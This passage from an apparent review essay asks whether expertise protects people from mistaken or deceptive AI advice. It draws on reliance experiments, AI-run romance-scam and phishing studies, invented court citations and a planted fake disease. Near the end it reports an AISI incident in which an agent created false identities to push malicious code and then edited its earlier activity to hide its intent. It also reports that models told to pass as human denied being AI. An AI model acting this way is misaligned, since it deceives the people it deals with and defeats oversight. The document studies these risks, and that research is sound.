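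On those five items, wrong advice cut the non-experts' accuracy in art from .512 to .340, a drop of 17.2 percentage points, and the professionals' accuracy in dermatology from .510 to .439, a drop of 7.1 points. Liu calls this difference descriptive, because both the tasks and the people differed. Dermatologists might have lost just as much on the art task, and the non-experts might have lost less on a task where they found the AI system less believable.

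The professionals also got only about half of the five skin cases right before they saw any advice. On these cases they had no more right answers to defend than the non-experts had in art. Their smaller loss seems to come from a greater reluctance to change their minds, as the next table suggests. It counts only cases in which the person and the AI system disagreed and one of them was right:

| Group | Changed a wrong answer when the advice was right | Gave up a right answer when the advice was wrong |
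|---|---|---|
| Non-experts judging art | 31% | 33% |
| Dermatology professionals | 10% | 15% |
| Dermatology physicians with CORA | 64% | 35% |

The dermatology professionals in the second row did not change their answers more often when the advice was right than when it was wrong, so they were not using their knowledge to separate good advice from bad. They mostly ignored the system, which limited the harm from its mistakes but also meant they missed most of its help. The physicians with CORA gave up more right answers, but they were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the advice was right as when it was wrong, possibly because they had citations to examine.

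The art data show more directly the downside of resisting the system's advice in general. People who kept more of their accuracy on the five items with wrong advice tended to do worse on the 19 with right advice (a correlation of −0.42). The relationship was weaker among the dermatology professionals, perhaps because so few of them followed the system at all.

### Four things called expertise

Studies that disagree about whether expertise protects people are often measuring different things:

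- *Subject knowledge* is the ability to answer the question without help.
- *Seniority* is a person's rank or number of years in the job.
- *Confidence* is how capable people believe they are.
- *Familiarity with AI* is experience of using AI systems or training in how they fail.

Subject knowledge is the factor most simply linked to resisting wrong advice, since people can only defend a right answer if they have one. Liu's reanalysis of a trip-planning experiment with 258 people illustrates this. On tasks with wrong advice, final accuracy ranged from 21 to 72 percent across the six conditions and differed greatly between the simple and complex versions. Most of the difference between versions was already there in people's first answers, and once Liu took those into account, complexity had no statistically significant effect. Wrong advice lowered average accuracy by less than 2 points.

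Senior professionals usually know more about their subject, and seniority did help with the mammograms and the aneurysms. But it can also make people disregard advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, the original study of the dermatology professionals, found that those with more experience relied less on the AI system, while those inclined to trust technology relied on it more. Relying less helps only when the system is wrong. Years in a job are also a poor measure of what someone knows about a particular case, because a senior dermatologist may rarely see some conditions that a specialist colleague sees every week.

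Confidence can be completely unrelated to knowledge. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 Americans who had invested in shares to rank three anonymised drug companies as investments. Each participant then discussed their ranking with an AI system, which argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned it beforehand. Participants ranked the companies again after the discussion. To measure how far each person moved towards the system's ranking, the researchers added up how many places each company was from its position in that ranking, which gives a distance from 0 to 4, and checked how much the distance shrank.

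People who called themselves advanced or expert investors moved 0.96 towards the AI system on average, while beginners and intermediate investors moved 1.40. Among the more experienced investors, 38.6 percent changed their ranking at all, compared with 52.0 percent of the less experienced. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and the researchers treat the analysis as exploratory. The less experienced group did report significantly more influence from the conversation, and their confidence in their ranking rose by 8.8 points out of 100, compared with 4.0 for the others.

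This is weak evidence that expertise protects people, since the participants were private investors who rated their own expertise and no ranking was objectively right. A participant who resisted the AI system might have been well informed or just confident. The self-described experts also rated the system as more ethically trustworthy than the others did, so suspicion does not explain why they changed their rankings less.

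Another result from the experiment is more worrying for people who rely on their own judgment of an adviser. When the AI system fitted its arguments to a person's circumstances and values, 59.2 percent changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 percent when it did not. People noticed that it had influenced them more, but they did not rate it as more correct or trustworthy. Those who disagreed with it most at the start judged its advice less correct than others did, yet they moved furthest towards it, partly because they had more room to move.

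Making people's confidence more accurate does not necessarily help either. In a logical-reasoning experiment that Liu reanalysed, a tutorial made people better at estimating their own performance. Those who had misjudged themselves at first reduced their average error from 1.67 to 1.14. But the tutorial had no detectable effect on how often they answered correctly when the AI advice was wrong.

Experience with AI has not protected clinicians much from its errors. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians diagnosed cases on which an AI system was wrong. Those with experience of AI were right 64 percent of the time alone and 55 percent with the system, compared with 65 and 55 percent for those without experience. Accuracy fell by 6 percentage points among physicians and 23 among advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners,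 but the confidence intervals were too wide to establish whether the two groups differed.

The results for familiarity are consistent with those for the trained doctors in Pakistan and for the computing professionals, who noticed no more of a compromised assistant's faults than general users did. A doctor who knows that language models invent facts still has to identify which facts in a recommendation are invented. Self-rated knowledge also did not detectably protect the students in the Jones experiments, perhaps because it measured their confidence more than their ability to answer the questions.

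### When knowledge protects people

Knowledge helps by giving people an answer of their own to compare with the system's. When the two differ, the professional has a reason to look again. But even a good answer of her own may not justify rejecting the advice. Suppose that a doctor and an AI system each choose between two diagnoses, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Let *p* be the doctor's accuracy and *a* the system's. When they disagree, the chance that the doctor is right is

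p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + a(1 − p)]

With *p* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.9, her chance of being right when she and the system disagree is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31 percent. If she has nothing else to go on, she should accept the system's answer, and she will then take the wrong advice every time she was right and the system was wrong. In an experiment, this would count as a complete failure to resist wrong advice, even though deferring is her best policy. If she is right 95 percent of the time instead of 80, that chance rises to about 68 percent, and she should keep her own answer.

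General competence therefore protects a professional only if she is better than the system, or thinks she is. The mammogram readers had just seen the system get 10 cases right, so many of them might reasonably have thought it was better than they were. A reason to doubt the advice in a particular case helps more. A reader who knows that an artery often widens harmlessly at a certain point can reject a false alarm there, even if the system is more accurate overall.

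People lack such reasons when a case is at the limit of their competence. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved performance overall but led readers to follow its wrong suggestions on hard cases. In the lung trial, too, the pathologists had usually made the same mistake without the model. If people and models find the same cases hard, the formula is wrong to assume that their mistakes are unrelated. Agreement between the doctor and the system is then weaker evidence that both are right, and there is less disagreement to prompt a second look.

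Research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, found that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify. It also found that junior trainees and non-specialists agreed with wrong outputs more often. Both groups have fewer ways to check the advice.

Plausible explanations make the problem worse, because they supply reasons that compete with the professional's own. The citations in Chanda and colleagues' study had this effect when they seemed to support a wrong answer. Explanations that show how a system reached its verdict don't reliably expose its mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

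People can also stop using knowledge they still have. In a chess experiment that Liu reanalysed, participants chose a move, saw the AI system's suggestion and could then change their minds. For some of them, the system's accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent after the twentieth problem. These participants' final choices were good 69.6 percent of the time in the ten problems before the drop, 20.8 percent in the next five and 32.8 percent in the five after that.

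Their first choices, made before they saw the advice, did not get noticeably worse, but the participants kept replacing them with the system's moves. Part of the fall came from losing good advice, because the 69.6 percent already included the system's help. But of the 48 participants who had done well enough beforehand for a fair comparison, only about 4 returned to at least 90 percent of their earlier level by the end.

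Professionals who are short of time may accept a recommendation without forming their own view, or ignore it because comparing it with their own view takes too long. Wolczynski and colleagues describe a field study by Lebovitz and colleagues of radiologists in three departments. In two of them, radiologists stopped using the AI system's results because reconciling them with their own judgement was too demanding.

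### Rejecting correct advice

Professionals who ignore an AI system's advice avoid its mistakes but also lose its help. Research reviewed by Wolczynski and colleagues found that experienced radiologists are more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicts their first diagnosis. Professional forecasters give less weight to an algorithm's advice than lay people do, and their forecasts are less accurate as a result. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this reluctance to take advice mainly to how competent people feel. Professionals are also slow to discover what they lose by ignoring advice, because doctors often never hear whether a diagnosis was right, and financial advisers may wait years to see how an investment turned out.

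A constructed example shows what underreliance can cost. A doctor is right on 70 of 100 cases alone and a system is right on 90, with unrelated mistakes. The doctor alone is right on 7 cases, and the system alone is right on 27. The following totals use the rates in the table above:

| How the doctor responds to disagreement | Mistakes corrected | Right answers lost | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
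| Like the dermatology professionals | 2.7 | 1.0 | 71.7 |
| Like the physicians with CORA | 17.4 | 2.5 | 84.9 |
| Always follows the system | 27 | 7 | 90 |

Of the three doctors, the one most resistant to the AI system's advice changes the fewest right answers to wrong ones, but she also ends with the fewest right answers overall. A study that reported only the changes from right to wrong would make her look like the safest of the three.

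Trials with language models suggest that doctors miss much of the benefit. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with the model had a median score of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors performed better with AI assistance than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave a first or a second opinion. However, doctors working with the system did not clearly outperform the system alone.

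These results do not prove that the doctors read correct advice and rejected it. In the 2024 trial, some may have asked the model too little or not consulted it on the cases where they needed it. But the pattern is now common enough that an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA argued that human supervision could make some AI-assisted care worse, as Medical Economics reports.

The argument for letting the system decide is strongest when nobody has caused its mistakes deliberately. In the constructed example, always following the system is best because it is wrong in only 10 cases, and these errors do not depend on who the patient is. If somebody had tampered with the system to favour a certain drug, the 10 wrong cases could all be patients for whom that drug was harmful. Average accuracy would be the same, but a doctor who followed every recommendation could not prevent the harm.

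### Simulated systems and inserted errors

Many of these experiments do not involve a working AI system. In *The AI that wasn't* (2025), the economist Collins complains that researchers often write the supposed system's answers themselves. One team he quotes simulated an AI system that identified the main source of carbohydrate in pictures of meals with 75 percent accuracy, because the researchers wanted to control how often the system erred and in what way. Another team told participants that its model was 85 percent accurate when the true figure was 70.8 percent.

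This kind of control is useful because a good model may make too few mistakes to study. But participants who suspect a trick may behave differently from people at work. The mistakes can also differ from a real system's. A researcher who changes a diagnosis may introduce an error that is cruder than a model's own, and so easier to notice, or one that is better disguised.

The frequency of mistakes is even less realistic. Suggestions were wrong on 30 percent of the later mammograms, 21 percent of the art and skin items, and half of the cases for the doctors who received altered advice from GPT-4o. The lung model was wrong in 2.3 percent of observations. People who see a mistake in every third case have many chances to become suspicious, but they may stop checking if only one case in 44 is wrong. Still, the total harm from a system that is rarely wrong can be small even if people accept most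 of its mistakes. Estimating how many patients a real system would harm therefore requires multiplying the rate of overreliance from an experiment by that system's own error rate.

Inserted errors also differ from deception. In the mammogram study, the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, and no AI system produced them in pursuit of a goal. A system trying to mislead a doctor could give false answers mainly on cases she found hard, cite sources that seemed to agree, and be right about everything she could check. The results for citations and hard cases suggest that she would then resist far less often than the averages imply. Rahman and colleagues' AI system had a goal it did not disclose, but none of its rankings was wrong. To measure how well professionals resist deception, researchers would have to give a model a goal that conflicts with the patient's interest and let it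 choose when to lie.

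## Fraud, court filings and other cases outside the laboratory

Unlike participants in most experiments, the target of a scam does not know that she may be dealing with an AI system, and the sender wants something that would harm her. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, imitated a romance scam as closely as their ethics board allowed. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked each one to message two people on WhatsApp for a week. One of the two was an AI agent, a program that acts over many steps without a person directing each one. It ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and was instructed to pass as human.

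The AI and human partners both followed a plan based on real scammers' handbooks and tried to win trust through attention and sympathy. On the seventh day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for a scammer's request for money. Participants trusted the AI partner significantly more, and 46 percent installed the app at its request, compared with 18 percent for the human partner.

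Only 22 people finished the study, and the percentages represent 10 who complied with the AI partner and 4 who complied with the human. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 65 percent for the AI and from 7 to 39 percent for the human. The strength of the comparison also depends on how many people agreed to both requests. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, a result this uneven would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. If none of them did, it would occur about 18 percent of the time.

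The requests also differed, with the human partner recommending a puzzle app and the AI partner a productivity app, each with its own pretext. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, and real scammers have far more practice. Participants had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying. The study is reasonable evidence that a model can keep up a false identity for a week and win as much trust as a briefly trained person, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many people would lose money to an AI scammer.

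When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI system, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. That explanation also fits the experiment with Alex's emails, in which people hardly considered that a chatbot might be the author until somebody mentioned it. One participant became suspicious during the week and asked her partner about it, but she believed the denial. Asking offers little protection. The researchers put such questions 300 times to models from three companies that had similar instructions to pass as human, and no model admitted to being an AI system.

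Real romance scams still rely mostly on people. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficked and forced to work there. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, improve their wording and draft replies. Nobody described a scam that AI ran from start to finish, and insiders said forced labour still cost less. Unlike the agent in the experiment, ChatGPT assists people in these compounds who do the deceiving themselves.

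### Phishing messages

Phishing is fraud that uses messages to trick people into clicking a link or giving away information. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024; final journal version August 2026) compared text messages written by GPT-4 with messages written by students at Brigham Young University. Each of the 25 participants had supplied some personal details and received 12 printed messages tailored to them, six from GPT-4 and six from the students. They ranked the messages and marked the point in the ranking above which they would intend to click.

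Participants said they would click on 28.0 percent of GPT-4's messages and 21.3 percent of the students'. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.9 points in the students' favour to 16.3 points in GPT-4's. When the researchers then told participants that AI had written at least one of the messages, they identified the source correctly 52 percent of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing.

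The Utah news outlet KSL reported that people are more likely to fall for AI-written scams, and that AI messages matched or outperformed human ones in 80 percent of cases. The paper's comparison of intended clicks gives a lower figure. GPT-4 did better with 12 participants, the students did better with 7, and they tied with 6, so GPT-4 matched or beat the students in 72 percent of cases. If ties are counted in the students' favor instead, the students matched or beat GPT-4 in 52 percent.

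*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier trial that measured real clicks. In it, 30 to 44 percent of recipients clicked on links in emails written by GPT, compared with 69 to 79 percent for emails written by hand using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making messages convincing. The trial had only 112 participants and used models that are now old. Francia and colleagues cite a larger study, set in a big organisation, in which AI-written emails were as effective as those written by communications professionals.

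A model's messages are much cheaper to produce than a person's, even if they are no more convincing. A fraudster who fools 2 percent of recipients gets 2 victims by writing to 100 people and 200 by writing to 10,000. The harm from AI can therefore grow without people becoming easier to deceive.

Familiarity with a subject did not make people more wary of messages about it. Participants said they would click on 38 percent of messages about their jobs and 19 percent of those about their hobbies. A credit-union employee said one message looked just like the fraud alerts she received at work. People often get genuine messages about their jobs, so they have more reason to expect them, and knowing what a real alert looks like does not help them spot a good imitation.

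### Undisclosed accounts and a false video meeting

Unlike the participants in both of those studies, members of Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it, had not agreed to take part in research. Over several months ending in early 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there without disclosing their origin, which broke the forum's rules. Some comments described invented personal experiences. One account posed as a rape survivor and another as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025.

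The researchers reported in a draft that the comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did, measured by an award that members give to replies that changed their view. After widespread protests, the researchers decided not to publish, so the figure has not been peer reviewed. This was functional deception about who was speaking, because readers who took the accounts for real people formed a false belief that served the researchers' goal. The awards do not show that readers also formed false beliefs about the subject. People who ask strangers to challenge their views are probably easier to persuade than most.

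A false identity can also cost its victim money directly. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer (CFO). Hong Kong police said the employee suspected phishing at first, but then joined a video meeting in which deepfakes impersonated the CFO and several colleagues. The employee sent the fraudsters HK$200 million (about US$25 million) in 15 transfers, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

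The employee was right to be suspicious at first, but the meeting removed that suspicion because several people at once appeared to confirm the request. Tests that ask people to judge short clips of strangers do not measure this effect, because the viewer has no reason to trust the people in them. Calling the officer on a known number would have exposed the fraud, however realistic the video was. Francia's team recommends the same check for suspicious messages, according to KSL.

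### Invented cases in court

Unlike fraud, a chatbot's invention of a legal precedent usually involves no intent to deceive. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, lawyers who had used ChatGPT for research cited at least six decisions that did not exist. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that they stood by the decisions when the court questioned them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also invented. The chatbot's inventions were errors, but the judge found that the lawyers were responsible for their own misleading statements to the court. He fined them and their firm $5,000.

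Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains this database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. It listed 2,184 cases worldwide by 10 October 2026, according to the legal-data company Vaquill. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) had reported 712 in December 2025. Of the 1,492 American cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Cases involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

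Most of these lawyers had every opportunity to know about the problem. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, notes that it has persisted despite court orders on the use of AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Some lawyers even repeated the mistake after someone caught it:

- In Louisiana, a law clerk found false quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, which had written the draft, to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it, as The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports. The judge found seven more quotations that were invented or misrepresented.
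- In a New York trademark case, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations himself, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). His next two filings also contained false citations, and the court entered judgment against his client.
- The European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years over submissions that she had drafted with AI. Legal Cheek's *European Court of Human Rights bans lawyer over fake cases* (2026) reports that some of the cases she cited were real but contradicted her argument.

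Legal training gives little help in recognising an invented case. No lawyer knows every past decision, Charlotin told the news agency AFP, and citations follow a fixed format that a chatbot can easily copy. A dermatologist who receives a wrong diagnosis may have her own to compare it with, but a lawyer who reads an unfamiliar case name has to look it up. Lawyers know how to do this, so their expertise would protect them if they checked.

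Some of these lawyers may have trusted the wrong safeguard. The Louisiana lawyer believed that Claude's corrected version was accurate, and the New York lawyer used more AI to check the first AI's work. Others may have used research products sold to lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that such tools gave false information 17 to 33 percent of the time.

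However, a lawyer who files a false citation may not have believed it. In *Mata v. Avianca* the judge referred to "acts of conscious avoidance", meaning that the lawyers had chosen not to find out whether the citations were real. A lawyer with a deadline may also file a brief while half suspecting that a citation is wrong. The database therefore records people who relied on false output, and an unknown share of them were careless rather than deceived.

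Judges and their staff have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a US appeals court removed a Mississippi judge from a case after his court issued an order containing a nonexistent decision and statements by fictitious people. A law clerk had used AI to draft the order. An Oklahoma judge also admitted that an order he had drafted with ChatGPT's help cited two cases that did not exist. A court order takes effect before anyone outside the court has checked its citations, whereas an opponent and a judge can check a lawyer's citations before the court rules.

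### False references and a made-up disease

Experts also review scientific papers before publication, and false references still get through. In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, reported on the 4,841 papers accepted for the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It found about 100 invented references in roughly 50 of them, or about 1 percent. The authors and reviewers were specialists in the technology that probably produced the references. Reviewers seldom look up every reference, so many of them may have had no belief about the invented ones.

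Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team deliberately planted a falsehood online. They invented "bixonimania", a skin condition around the eyes supposedly caused by screens, and posted two fake studies of it in 2024. The studies contained obvious clues that they were fake. Some accounts say the made-up author thanked Starfleet Academy, from *Star Trek*, and Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* reports that the studies credited their funding to the "University of Fellowship of the Ring". Within weeks, chatbots including ChatGPT and Gemini were describing the disease as real. Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real* reports that some advised users to see an eye specialist.

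The case is unusually good evidence because the name was invented and nobody had written about bixonimania before. Any chatbot that described it as real must have drawn on the hoax, directly or through someone who repeated it. Anyone who opened the fake studies could have seen the jokes that would have exposed the fraud, but a user who read only a chatbot's summary saw the medical claims without the jokes.

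Three researchers at an Indian medical institute also cited the fake studies in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. The journal later retracted the paper, and its notice mentioned "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease", as Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. The researchers may have found the studies through a chatbot or an ordinary search, so the retraction is firm evidence that the references weren't properly checked but weaker evidence that an AI system misled the researchers.

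OpenAI said that its current models give more accurate health information, and Google said that the false answers came from older models. But when the journal *Nature* later asked ChatGPT about the disease, it first replied that the disease was probably made up, and a few days later that it was real. The chatbots gave false answers in error rather than to deceive, whereas Osmanovic Thunström's team deliberately deceived the chatbots.

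### An agent that invented its supporters

An AI agent can also deceive people because it helps with a task, even if its instructions do not mention deception. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed such a case in August 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given agents a difficult cybersecurity challenge inside a simulated network. It left them connected to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, to measure everything the models could do.

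One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

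The behaviour fits the functional definition closely. AISI had given the agent a goal, and the false identities were useful only if someone believed in them. If the maintainer had been certain to approve the code, the agent would have gained nothing by inventing supporters. The agent was therefore trying to cause the false belief, by Ward and colleagues' test. Because the maintainer refused, the case is firm evidence only of attempted deception. He may have believed for a while that the supporters were real people, but the report does not establish this.

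AISI is not sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed the situation was a fictional test. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by the intended route. The mistake does not fully explain the agent's conduct, because agents sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions.

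AISI reviewed all 122 runs of the challenge and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did in 1 of its 35. Many of the actions deceived nobody, so these are not rates of deception. One agent also left public messages that later agents found and used, which means the runs were not independent. Neither model is available to the public in the form AISI tested, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary use.

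The maintainer's refusal is encouraging, and his knowledge of software presumably helped. A member of the public was also suspicious enough to open the code in an isolated environment. But one careful maintainer's refusal doesn't show how often others would have approved the code, and AISI describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases.

### Why recorded cases give no rate

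AISI could count the failed attempts because it had a record of everything its agents did. Nobody has such a record for fraud or court filings. People seldom report a scam they recognized at once, and they cannot report one they never discover. The known cases are therefore mostly deceptions that worked for a while before someone discovered them, such as the fraud at Arup.

Court records are selected differently. A false citation enters Charlotin's database only if the court noticed it, so the database consists mainly of cases in which the court was not fooled. Crude mistakes are probably overrepresented, because an opponent can discover that a case does not exist by searching for its name, but has to read a real case to discover that it does not support the argument. The database also omits lawyers who corrected a chatbot's mistakes before filing, so it cannot show whether knowing that chatbots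 make these mistakes usually protects people.

The number of entries depends on how many documents people prepare with AI, how often those documents contain invented material, and how often such documents reach the database. Very different combinations give the same total. The figures below are constructed to match the 587 cases involving American lawyers:

| Documents prepared with AI | Share with invented material | Share of those that reach the database | Entries |
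|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 58.7% | 587 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 5.87% | 587 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 58.7% | 587 |

In the second row, more than 9,000 false documents go unrecorded, compared with about 400 in each of the other rows. The lawyers in the third row are ten times as careful as those in the first.

The growth of the database is just as hard to interpret. Cases involving American lawyers rose almost fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. Lawyers may have become more careless, or more of them may have started using AI. Judges also check citations more now that they know about the problem, and people are more likely to send cases to a database they have heard of. If AI use rose fivefold and the share of false documents that reached the database tripled, the count would rise fifteenfold even if lawyers using AI made mistakes at the same rate as before.

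Fraud statistics also rarely record whether the fraudster used AI. Francia and colleagues note that the FBI received 191,561 complaints about phishing and similar deception in 2025, with reported losses of $215.8 million. Those complaints include messages that people wrote without AI, and victims usually have no way of knowing whether AI wrote the message they received.

To measure a rate, researchers need a sample chosen without regard to whether anyone noticed a problem. GPTZero's check of conference papers came close because it started from every accepted paper, though its software may have missed some invented references. For the courts, researchers could draw filings at random and look up every citation. They would still need to ask the lawyers whether they had used AI, and lawyers who had not checked their citations would have a reason to deny it.
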